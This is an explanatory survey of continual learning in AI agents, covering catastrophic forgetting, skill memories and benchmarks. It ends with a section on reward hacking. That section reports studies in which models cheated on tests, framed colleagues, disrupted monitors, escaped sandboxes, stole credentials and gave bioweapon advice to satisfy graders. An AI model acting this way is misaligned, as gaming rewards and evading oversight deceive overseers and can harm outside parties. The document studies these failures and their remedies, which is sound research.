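Even good replay can't prevent forgetting in a network that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million weights on English and then taught them Spanish. A model that had seen 20 tokens of text per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

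### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model for a particular purpose, can badly damage the abilities the model already had. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that it lowered general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. One model correctly acknowledged 99.6% of queries that weren't about food before it was trained on nutrition, and 10.7% afterwards.

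These models had learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers from another source, such as an expert or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training dozens of copies, with different settings, of a language model with 3 billion weights, which learned to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and of a robot model that learned to pick up a can. As the new skill improved, old skills stayed nearly unchanged with reinforcement learning but got substantially worse with supervised fine-tuning.

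Their explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closest to what the model already does. In the earlier conflict between aircraft Q and R, slowing either one was a good command. Suppose a model slows Q 60% of the time, slows R 20% of the time and otherwise does something useless. Reinforcement learning can simply remove the useless commands, which leaves 75% for Q and 25% for R. Supervised training on a controller who always slows R has to push R to 100%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old:

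KL = Σ new × ln(new / old)

The divergence is 0.22 for reinforcement learning here and 1.61 for supervised training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that a closely related divergence, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, they also worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depends on which answers the model learns.

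Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in models with up to 8 billion weights, and traced it to training on the model's current outputs. Supervised training still caused forgetting when the model had written the correct answers before training began, but much less when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

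The order of the tasks explains only part of the forgetting. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on a series of tasks cut a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, from 47.5% to 30.6%. Training on all the tasks together still lowered the score by 14.3 points, while reinforcement learning preserved general abilities.

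#### The case for better-tuned supervised training

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of this difference comes from training settings. Engineers usually pick the learning rate and batch size that give the best score on the new task. In one of the earlier tool-use experiments, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1 point but preserved 9 points of general ability. In the worst case of forgetting from *Retaining by Doing*, different settings let supervised fine-tuning match reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

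Most of the observed losses were in tasks where the model has to write something, such as code or a worked solution, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. The model may therefore still have some of the knowledge it seems to have forgotten, but have trouble producing a usable answer.

A lower learning rate doesn't always reduce forgetting. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a model with 14 billion weights followed instructions correctly 64.2% of the time before training. After one pass through the data, this fell to 54.3% at the higher learning rate and 40.5% at the lower one. Forgetting also depends on which model wrote the training answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a large Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and a Google Gemma model, and the Gemma model's scores fell on a much broader range of tests.

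#### Forgetting within reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting even when the set of problems never changes. Once a model solves a problem on every attempt, the problem stops contributing to training, and nothing protects that skill as the weights keep changing. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by collecting successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and using them for supervised training, either in the original order or shuffled.

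For each problem, they compared the model's final success rate with its best at any earlier point. When a Llama model learned coding from the answers in their original order, its success rate on each problem ended an average of 12.4 points below its best, compared with 4.3 points when the answers were shuffled. Its overall success rate rose in both cases, so that figure alone would have hidden the losses. Replaying earlier successes reduced the forgetting, including in actual reinforcement learning.

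Forgetting also depends on the type of model. *CFA* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on four text-only models changed average scores by less than one point, and the largest drop on any one benchmark was 7.2%. Models that also process images forgot severely in ways standard reporting missed. For text, reinforcement learning is the safer default when nobody has tuned the settings to protect old skills, but it needs a reward and usually more computing. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), it also learned the new task more slowly.

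### Self-distillation

Many jobs provide examples of good work but no reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use such examples while still training the model on its own outputs:

1. The model, acting as the student, answers a question without help.
2. A second copy, acting as the teacher, sees the same question along with an expert's answer.
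3. At each word of the student's answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next word.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

On a tool-use test, the model solved 42% of the problems by itself and all of them when it could see an expert's answer. It could therefore use its answers from the second condition to teach itself to do better in the first. The researchers then trained one model on chemistry, tool use and medicine in turn, and it kept each skill as it learned the next. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on. In another test, the model learned about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It answered 89% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that used the new facts indirectly,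 the figures were 98% and 80%.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It did worse on a model with 3 billion weights, which wasn't good enough at learning from an example in its context. It did better by 4 points on a model with 7 billion weights and by 7 points on one with 14 billion.

Part of that advantage came from the settings. Joshi and colleagues repeated the comparison, choosing settings for both methods by the sum of new-task gain and change in old abilities:

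| New task | Method | Gain on new task (points) | Loss of old abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Supervised | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | Self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | Supervised | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Tool use | Self-distillation | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar examination questions | Supervised | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar examination questions | Self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Self-distillation was clearly better only on the law questions. It also worked with a wider range of learning rates, which is useful when there is no time to test many.

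A related method failed badly over a longer sequence. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, with a teacher that could see feedback or solutions. Accuracy in mathematics first rose from 33% to 56% but was back at 34% after the fourth task. Tool use ended at 10%, down from 49% before any of this training. In a version where the teacher followed changes in the student more quickly, accuracy collapsed to almost zero after the third task. Standard reinforcement learning gained less at first but ended above the original model in every category.

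Wang and colleagues think the teacher and student reinforce each other's errors. A reward scores an answer as a whole, whereas this teacher corrects every word, so any flaw it has acquired enters the training many times. Performance fell most on tasks moderately similar to the new one, which were close enough for the training to affect them but too different to benefit.

### Sparse updates and self-written training data

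Since forgetting comes from shared weights, another approach is to change very few of them. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one layer of a model with a pool of a million memory slots. The model reads only a few slots for each word. To teach it new information, they updated only the slots it read heavily for that information but rarely for ordinary text. Search engines similarly give more weight to a word that is common in one document but rare elsewhere.

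The 1.3-billion-weight model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. Its score on a different set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. Updating every slot the model read still caused severe forgetting, so choosing the right slots was essential. The tests covered facts rather than skills, and the model had to have the memory pool from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to existing models and again found little forgetting, although the balance between learning and retention varied with the task. In 2025, Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed Hope, a layered design in which some blocks of weights change often and others rarely.

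A model can also write its own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage, writes notes on what follows from it and trains on those notes. The model then answers questions without seeing the passage, and reinforcement learning rewards the notes that led to the best answers. Training on the passage alone raised the share of correct answers only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Training on the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%, or 47.0% after reinforcement learning, slightly above the 46.3% achieved with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1.

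SEAL has no protection against forgetting, and scores on earlier passages fell gradually as the model learned new ones. It is also slow, because testing each set of notes means fine-tuning a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. The main experiment tried five sets of notes for each of 50 passages in two rounds, which would take four to six hours if the tests ran one after another. Each passage also needed a set of questions with known answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) found that older models in the same family often failed to write usable training material.

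### Why most suppliers retrain in batches

All of these are research results on fairly small models. In January 2026 Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues still described AI systems as static after deployment, able to adapt through their context but not their weights. Some narrow products are exceptions. Advertising and recommendation systems have long updated their weights as new clicks arrive, and in 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor described releasing new versions of its autocomplete model throughout the day, trained on which suggestions users accepted. In both cases a mistake does little harm and feedback arrives within seconds.

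The supplier of a general-purpose model has good reasons to collect new data and retrain occasionally. It can mix the new data with the old. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that including even a small share of specialist text in the original training improved results in that subject and reduced forgetting, compared with saving all of it for fine-tuning. The supplier can also test one version thoroughly, release it to everyone and return to the previous version if something goes wrong. If every customer's copy learned separately, each would need its own tests.

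Testing for forgetting is the hardest step to avoid. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the training itself, including how far the weights had moved and the error on the new task, but none separated harmful runs from harmless ones, so they had to test the old abilities directly. Three well-chosen benchmarks led to the same choice of settings as all nine, which reduces the testing needed. But this worked because the nine abilities mostly rose and fell together. An arrivals agent's ability to handle a rare emergency might not follow the average, so developers would have to test it after an update to know whether the agent still has it.

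## Storing experience and skills outside the weights

An agent that changes only its notes, written procedures and records of past jobs can't lose an old skill through new training. But it may still rewrite a good lesson until it is useless, follow a procedure that doesn't suit the job, or keep applying a rule that is no longer true.

### The cycle, step by step

Suppose an arrivals agent tells an aircraft to slow down. The crew takes two minutes to confirm, and the aircraft lands too close behind the one ahead. An agent that learns from this goes through some or all of the following steps:

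1. Act. The agent gives the command, and the harness records the traffic, the radio messages and the landing times. This record is an episode.
2. Judge the outcome. A program, a person or another language model decides whether the agent succeeded. Here a program can find the conflict from the landing times.
3. Distil. The model reads the episode and writes a lesson, such as "this airline's crews confirm slowly, so send speed changes two minutes earlier". It could also write a procedure, perhaps with a script that works out the latest safe moment for a command.
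4. Store. The harness saves the text with a short description, so that the agent can find it again.
5. Retrieve. When another of the airline's aircraft approaches, the agent searches the descriptions and loads the lesson into its context.
6. Revise. If the crews start to confirm promptly, the agent changes the lesson.
7. Delete. The agent removes duplicates and lessons that no longer hold.

An early mistake affects everything after it. If a busy radio frequency, not the airline, caused the delay, the lesson is wrong from the start. The agent may also never find a correct lesson if its description is vague.

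In the most common format, a stored procedure, or skill, is a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md. The file gives the skill's name, a sentence or two describing when to use it, and the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents. At first the agent sees only the names and descriptions, and it loads the rest of a skill when that skill looks relevant, so a large library takes up little of its context.

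### From Voyager to SimSkill

Voyager, the Minecraft agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, was the first well-known language-model agent to run most of this cycle by itself. A language model proposed the next task, wrote a program to carry it out, and revised the program using the game's feedback and error messages. When a program worked, Voyager added it to a library that later programs could call, so complicated skills could build on simple ones.

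*SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to SUMO, a widely used open-source road traffic simulator. Each SimSkill skill combines written instructions, which the model can adapt, with scripts that run the same way every time, whereas Voyager's skills were fixed functions. SimSkill also keeps pages of facts about traffic and the simulator, and a full record of every episode, including failures.

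Three agents with different instructions share the work. The curriculum agent searches the skills, pages and past failures for a gap, then proposes a task that is new, useful and a little beyond what the memory covers. The action agent retrieves at most ten skills and pages, writes scripts and runs the simulation. The critic agent checks that the results are reproducible, that they support the action agent's claims and that nothing is missing. If the critic rejects the work, a new action agent receives the criticism and tries again, up to three attempts in total. SimSkill then saves whatever is new and reusable. After about ten changes, a maintenance routine merges duplicates, repairs broken links and scripts, and removes whatever later work has replaced.

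In one episode, the curriculum agent found that the library had methods for making traffic lights react to traffic, but none for switching them according to predicted arrivals. The action agent built such a controller and tested it with an arbitrary minimum green time of 8 seconds. At that setting, the lights nearly always switched at the earliest permitted moment, so the test showed little about whether prediction helped. The critic rejected this attempt. The second attempt used a better experiment and passed, although it found no clear advantage for prediction. SimSkill saved the procedure and a page on when prediction helps. It also added a rule to an existing skill: try several values of the important settings before comparing controllers.

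SimSkill can also learn from failed tasks. The curriculum agent once assumed that SUMO couldn't simulate bicycle sharing, because the memory contained nothing about it. The action agent argued for some version of this claim three times, and each time the critic found a way to make the simulator do it. SimSkill saved no skill, but it wrote a page on what SUMO can do and corrected two other pages. It also concluded that the absence of a feature from its memory is no evidence that the simulator lacks it. Applying this lesson would have meant changing the curriculum agent's instructions, which SimSkill had no mechanism to do, so the lesson was lost when the session ended.

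In about 80 hours over five days, SimSkill grew from 5 skills and 10 pages to 150 skills and 153 pages. It revised skills 60 times and pages 201 times. Some revisions fixed errors found only through reuse, such as a map-downloading script that failed for places with negative longitudes. Liu and colleagues then tested the system on two sets of 40 new tasks with three language models. The verified success rate rose by up to 25 percentage points, but the memory didn't help every model.

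The system depends heavily on its critic, because an error the critic misses may affect many later tasks. During development, the workflow often stopped when the action agent reported success, without calling the critic, so unchecked results could enter the memory. This happened because the workflow consists of written instructions, which a language model can overlook. Liu and colleagues added reminders, and suggest using ordinary program code to check the most important steps.

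### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

Language models can merge new experience with old by rewriting their notes as they go, as the demanding version of cumulative learning requires, but so far they do it badly. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 coloured-grid puzzles, similar to those in *Continual-ARC*, that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The researchers gave the model the correct solutions and had it write lessons for solving such puzzles. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, but its accuracy fell to about 53% by the tenth round when it updated the lessons after each puzzle.

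Some decline is to be expected when experimenters choose puzzles a model has already solved, because part of that success was luck. But luck can't explain why the lessons written in one go did no harm. Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger test of 33 puzzles ten times. On average, the model solved 58.5% of them without notes, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten, so most of the damage came from repeating the updates. This differs from catastrophic forgetting because the tasks hadn't changed.

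Stronger models have the same problem, though less severely. In another test, a coding agent had full control over its notes and could inspect, revise or delete them as it liked:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Highest accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

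All four improved at first and then declined. Only Claude Sonnet 5 ended above the level it had reached without memory.

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. The model groups together episodes that don't share a rule, it drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, and it writes lessons that are too narrow if its recent tasks were all alike. As an example of the second cause, an arrivals agent might correctly note that one airline's crews confirm slowly at night, then later shorten the note to "crews confirm slowly" and start sending every speed change too early. If the agent has kept only the shortened note, no later rewrite can recover the missing conditions.

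The simplest protection is to keep the original records of each episode. When agents in the puzzle experiments could choose between keeping, deleting and summarising records, they mostly kept them, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise everything. Agents that couldn't summarise did as well as those that could choose. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent with lessons from 8 examples succeeded 64% of the time, but with lessons from 128 it succeeded 20% of the time, the same as with no memory. An agent that kept the original records kept performing well.

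This is evidence against merging every item as it arrives, at least when a current language model does the merging. Occasional merging from complete records looks much safer. Zhang and colleagues think agents will eventually have to summarise, because the records keep growing and are hard to combine into anything more general.

### Skills that do harm

An accurate skill can still be wrong for a particular task. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) had one agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 attempt the same tasks with different skills or none. They attributed a failure to a skill if the agent passed the same task without that skill or with a similar one. After removing duplicates and doubtful cases, they had 125 such failures.

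Few of the skills were obviously irrelevant. A skill that seems to fit is more dangerous, because the agent is more likely to follow it. In 86 of the 125 cases, the skill led the agent to omit or get wrong a required part of the task, such as a data field, a calculation or an output format. In another 24, the agent put its work in the wrong place, and in 13 the skill didn't match the software environment.

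Dong and colleagues also found 182 cases in which the agent passed but the skill increased both the time taken and the amount of text, and more than doubled at least one of them. In 114 cases the skill prescribed too much procedure, most often too much checking. The length of the skill was usually not the problem. Their example of a typical skill includes the instruction to "run the full test suite and fix all failures before stopping", which could turn a small change into a long repair job.

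These numbers don't measure how often skills do harm, because Dong and colleagues set out to collect harmful cases. The agent passed the same task without a skill in only 38 of the 125 failures. In the other 87, it passed with a different skill, so it might have failed without any. Each comparison also rests on single runs, and an agent can fail by chance. SkillsBench, one of the two test sets they used, gives a better indication of frequency. Skills selected by its developers helped on average but lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks.

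Public skills carry the added risk of deliberate attack. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) cites an analysis that found 620 malicious skills among 150,108 in public collections, or about one in 240. In another study it cites, attacks hidden in skill files succeeded up to 80% of the time. Skills written without malicious intent can also contain passwords, unsafe commands or file locations that exist only on their author's computer. An operator therefore has good reason to test a new skill before use, as with new software. SimSkill runs skills from outside on representative tasks before accepting them.

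### Rules that are true in one task and false in the next

Testing a skill on past tasks won't reveal that it relies on a rule that held for all of them but will fail on the next. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) examines this problem through the files an agent wrote. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the aim. Each game has several levels, and what works on one may fail on the next. The agent kept notes and wrote scripts to analyse the game, while the harness logged every move and its result.

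In one game, the player has to bring two markers together, and the horizontal controls are mirrored. The direction that worked on level 4 was wrong on level 5, and the controls flipped again on level 6. In all three runs, Claude Opus 5 wrongly kept using the level 4 direction on level 5. The log couldn't have prevented this mistake, because everything in it up to then supported the old direction.

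In one run, the agent corrected the value in its script, reused it on level 6, and was wrong again. In the other two, the agent rewrote the script to take the direction as a parameter, a value supplied each time the script runs. On level 6 it tried both directions and found the right one within a few moves. But in all three runs, the notes still stated the direction as a fact about each level, never as something to check on arrival.

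The minimum gap between landings could also be made a parameter. A conflict-detection skill with a one-minute minimum written into it will keep accepting one-minute gaps after the authorities raise the minimum to two, whereas a skill that requires the minimum as an input makes the agent look up the current value. But somebody must first realise that the value can change. The game-playing agent made the direction a parameter only after a mistake that wasted a few moves. In air traffic control, designers would have to identify such values beforehand. An agent can also turn a parameter back into a fixed value. In a run with a smaller Qwen model, a script for level 2 of another game took the step size as a parameter, but the version for level 3 hard-coded it again.

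The mirrored-controls case comes from three runs of one game, but Wu and colleagues counted what happened to scripts in seven runs with three models. Scripts called other scripts 630 times, and only 33 of those calls were to scripts from an earlier level. The agent wrote 2,319 scripts before a change of level, and it neither reused nor rewrote 74% of them after the change. It mostly carried knowledge forward by writing new scripts that kept the general rules of the game and dropped the details of the old level.

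The agent, meanwhile, kept adding to its notes without removing old entries. In one game it described the player's piece as two cells wide, "corrected" this to one cell, then restored the original description, and all three versions stayed in the file. The agent coped because it could check any claim against the log, but a person would find it harder to work out from such notes what the agent currently believes. The best run completed all 183 levels with a complete record of the evidence but no growing library of skills like Voyager's.

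### Comparisons with agents that keep nothing

Measuring how much memory helps an agent requires running the same agent without it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) made this comparison on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. Every agent could search about 700 policy documents and attempted each task four times, with a simulated customer whose wording varied. Some agents also had a memory, initially empty, to which they added a rule after each conversation about what to do in a given situation.

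In one feedback condition, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table gives the average success rate over the four rounds.

| Model | No memory | Right or wrong only | Correct actions after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

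Agents with and without memory did about equally well in the first round, when there was little to remember. By the fourth round, Mistral Large with corrections had gone from solving 9 tasks to solving 23, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 26 to 48.

Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, and 5 with right-or-wrong feedback. Those five are weak evidence, since a second run without memory would probably have solved a few of the 84 by luck. But after solving a task, the agent that received right-or-wrong feedback solved it again in the next round 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent that received corrections. The corrected agent had probably solved some harder tasks by following a rule it didn't always apply properly.

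The main weakness is that the tasks were repeated. An agent that has already seen the correct actions for a task only needs to recognise the situation and repeat them. That is useful in customer service but gives little evidence about new kinds of work. Tablan and colleagues argue that the agents did more than store answers, because one model could use another's rules. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of tasks with the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, compared with 17.0% with its own. But those rules came from the same 97 tasks. The feedback was also always correct, which it wouldn't be at a real bank. In addition, the authors' company makes the memory system they tested.

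*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether experience helps an agent with later tasks that are different. It has 100 tasks in each of five domains: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. The tasks go from easy to hard, and those that should teach a skill come before those that need it. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or change skills. Three models did the tasks this way and also attempted each task with all memory reset.

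Keeping experience raised the average score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, a relative gain of about 16%. Scores improved in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and domain. The largest gain was in healthcare, where GPT-5.3-Codex went from 0.379 to 0.614. Some of the improvement may come from learning what sort of answer the evaluator accepts. Every model did the tasks in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a good curriculum from the effect of having a memory at all.

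For two models and three domains, Guan and colleagues added a condition in which the agent kept its earlier tasks and feedback in context but wrote no skills. The average score was 0.469 with no memory, 0.585 with the retained context and 0.582 with both the context and a skill library, so writing skills added nothing on average. The library tended to help with exact answers and fixed procedures. The retained context alone usually led to better answers on open-ended questions, perhaps because skills tied the agent too closely to earlier solutions. GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often.

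Like the puzzle experiments, this supports keeping the original record while it fits in the context. The case for skills is stronger when a job is too long to fit in the context, but neither benchmark tests such a job.

### The Continual Learning Exam

The most realistic of these tests is the *Continual Learning Exam*, which more than 50 professionals wrote from their own work. It has 120 tasks from 89 occupations. Each task is a ladder of five levels, or 600 levels in total, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of an open-source processor design. It has to:

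1. compare the old version with the latest one and list the bug fixes that affect the chip;
2. use that list to explain why a counter on the chip gives wrong readings;
3. adapt the fixes to the old design and test them;
4. show which security fixes matter and prepare the design for approval;
5. write a notice of known faults for customers, including those with an even older chip.

The tasks differ from level to level, but what the agent learns on one level is useful on the next. The agent may need to reuse a tool, a piece of data, a strategy, a professional rule or a colleague's preference.

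To pass a level, the agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 19 items on the first level and 37 on the fifth. If it fails, the ladder ends and the remaining levels count as failures. In the first trial, agents could submit their work once per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad part of the checklist it had failed and could revise its work once.

The 17 configurations combined 11 models with four harnesses. The best, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of levels in the first trial and 47.7% in the second. It completed 28 of the 120 ladders (23.3%) in the second trial. The median gain from feedback and a revision was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points, while one configuration's score fell slightly.

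The published pass rates for each level count all 120 ladders, including those that ended before reaching that level. In the second trial, Claude Opus 5 passed level 1 on 103 ladders, level 2 on 68, level 3 on 47, level 4 on 40 and level 5 on 28. Dividing each number by the one before it gives the chance of passing a level once the agent has reached it. The table shows the results for four configurations.

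| Configuration | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Whole ladders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 86% | 66% | 69% | 85% | 70% | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 74% | 65% | 71% | 73% | 77% | 23 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Codex | 65% | 59% | 70% | 69% | 95% | 21 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Hermes-Agent | 74% | 46% | 49% | 35% | 43% | 3 |

The best configuration completed few ladders mainly because the risk of failure compounds. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each level would complete only 24% of ladders (0.75⁵). Qwen3.8-Max had a different problem. It did as well as Claude Sonnet 5 on level 1 but much worse once the work built on earlier levels.

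The high figures on later levels do not necessarily show learning, because an agent reaches level 5 only on ladders where it has already passed four times, and these are likely to be the ones that suit it best. Some figures also rest on very few cases. GPT-5.6-Sol's 95% is 21 ladders out of 22, and Qwen3.8-Max's 43% is 3 out of 7.

Some of the failed levels may have deserved to pass. A language-model agent marked the submissions, and in a validation sample it agreed with human judges on 96.9% of checklist items. A level has 27 items on average, and a single wrong mark is enough to fail perfect work. If the disagreements were independent, more than half of all submissions would contain at least one. Mistakes probably cluster in difficult submissions, which would reduce the number of submissions affected.

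The exam's main limitation is that it doesn't measure the value of memory. In both trials the agents kept their notes and skills from one task to the next, so the difference between the trials reflects feedback and a second attempt. Within a ladder, the agent's earlier files and the changes it made in the simulated applications also remain available, so on level 2 of the chip task, an agent that had learned nothing could still open the list it made on level 1. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges this and describes the comparison that would isolate knowledge carried from task to task. It would use the same model, tasks, feedback and budgets, but reset the harness to its initial state before each task.

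With the same six models and one revision, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2% of levels and OpenClaw passed 16.8%. That difference is about twice the median gain from feedback, so the software around a model, or harness, clearly matters. But harnesses also differ in how they assemble the context and run tools, and Hermes-Agent used almost twice as much text, so the comparison doesn't show how much stored experience and skills contribute.

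Newer models don't always do better either. In Hermes-Agent with one revision, Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 23.5% of levels, Gemini 3.7 Flash 33.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 30.7%. These results date from October 2026, and later models may score higher, but without the reset, a higher score could come from a more capable model with no useful memories. The missing run would be affordable, since the second trial with Claude Opus 5 cost about $721 and took 59 hours of working time.

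## How training can raise scores and still produce the wrong behaviour

A rising score means an agent is doing better by one measure, but the behaviour that raises it may be behaviour nobody wanted. The reward may leave out something people care about, so that the agent gains by neglecting it. Even if the reward is right, the training tasks may fit another goal equally well, and the agent may learn that one instead. The agent may also behave well at first and lose good habits as it goes on learning.

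### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

The arrival-control reward gives 10 points for a landing and −1,000 for a conflict, with no penalty for delay. Suppose the agent could also keep an aircraft in a holding pattern until the exercise ends. With four aircraft and one potential conflict, a correct speed command scores 40 and a wrong one scores −960. An agent that gives the correct command 98% of the time averages 0.98 × 40 − 0.02 × 960 = 20 points. If it holds one aircraft and lands the other three, it always scores 30. Training will therefore teach the agent to leave aircraft circling unless it can get its failure rate below 1%.

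An agent can sometimes raise its reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. Language models that learn to program are prone to it because their reward usually depends on whether a program passes a set of tests. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, coding agents that were supposed to fix a bug sometimes found the published fix and copied it.

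In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that such cheating can lead to other kinds of misconduct. They trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, in which a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious people. This is called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere.

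Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. The main version had four steps:

1. They trained each model on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, describing three ways to make tests report success without solving the problem.
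2. They gave it a short course of ordinary examples in following instructions.
3. They trained it by reinforcement learning on hard programming problems where all three cheats worked. The reward depended mainly on passing the tests.
4. They gave it six tests of misconduct, including whether it would frame a colleague or disrupt a monitoring system. For comparison, other copies went through the same reinforcement learning with the cheats blocked.

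Two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, learned to cheat, but two GPT-OSS models didn't. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved afterwards, with two runs for each model.

| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
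| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The averages depend heavily on the colleague test, without which the first run's average would be about 2.4%. The larger model clearly misbehaved more than its comparison copy. This was less certain for the smaller model, because its comparison copy had also got slightly worse. The invented documents alone increased misconduct in two of the four models, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in theirs. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the cheating was consistent but the wider misconduct was not. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B have also learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks, without such documents, and they showed almost no wider misconduct.

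*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, published in August 2026 by Richard Qi, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a much larger experiment with a more worrying result. The researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its permitted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. A copy from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader.

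The same model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or nothing to gain from misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, and they warn that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly reveal the problem. A good result on such a test is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will behave when misbehaving could raise its score.

#### Preventing the cheating or containing it

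MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked: preventing the model from cheating, adding safety training that covered a wide variety of situations, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting changes what the model learns from cheating without preventing it. During training, an instruction presents the cheat as acceptable, so the model isn't disobeying when it cheats. Developers remove that instruction before deploying the model.

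*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows the effect in two small Qwen models. They cheated nearly 100% of the time when their instructions included an extra sentence and almost never without it, so the habit was still there. Changing what a model has read about cheating seems to work less well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not stop the wider misconduct.

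To prevent cheating, developers have to find the flaws in their tasks before the model does. The MiMo developers had a separate agent search for exploits, repaired the tasks and repeated the search until it found no more. That is good practice, but a model that keeps improving during training may find flaws that the searching agent missed. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead restricted training to the directions in which the weights had moved during a run without cheating. This delayed cheating on mathematics problems.

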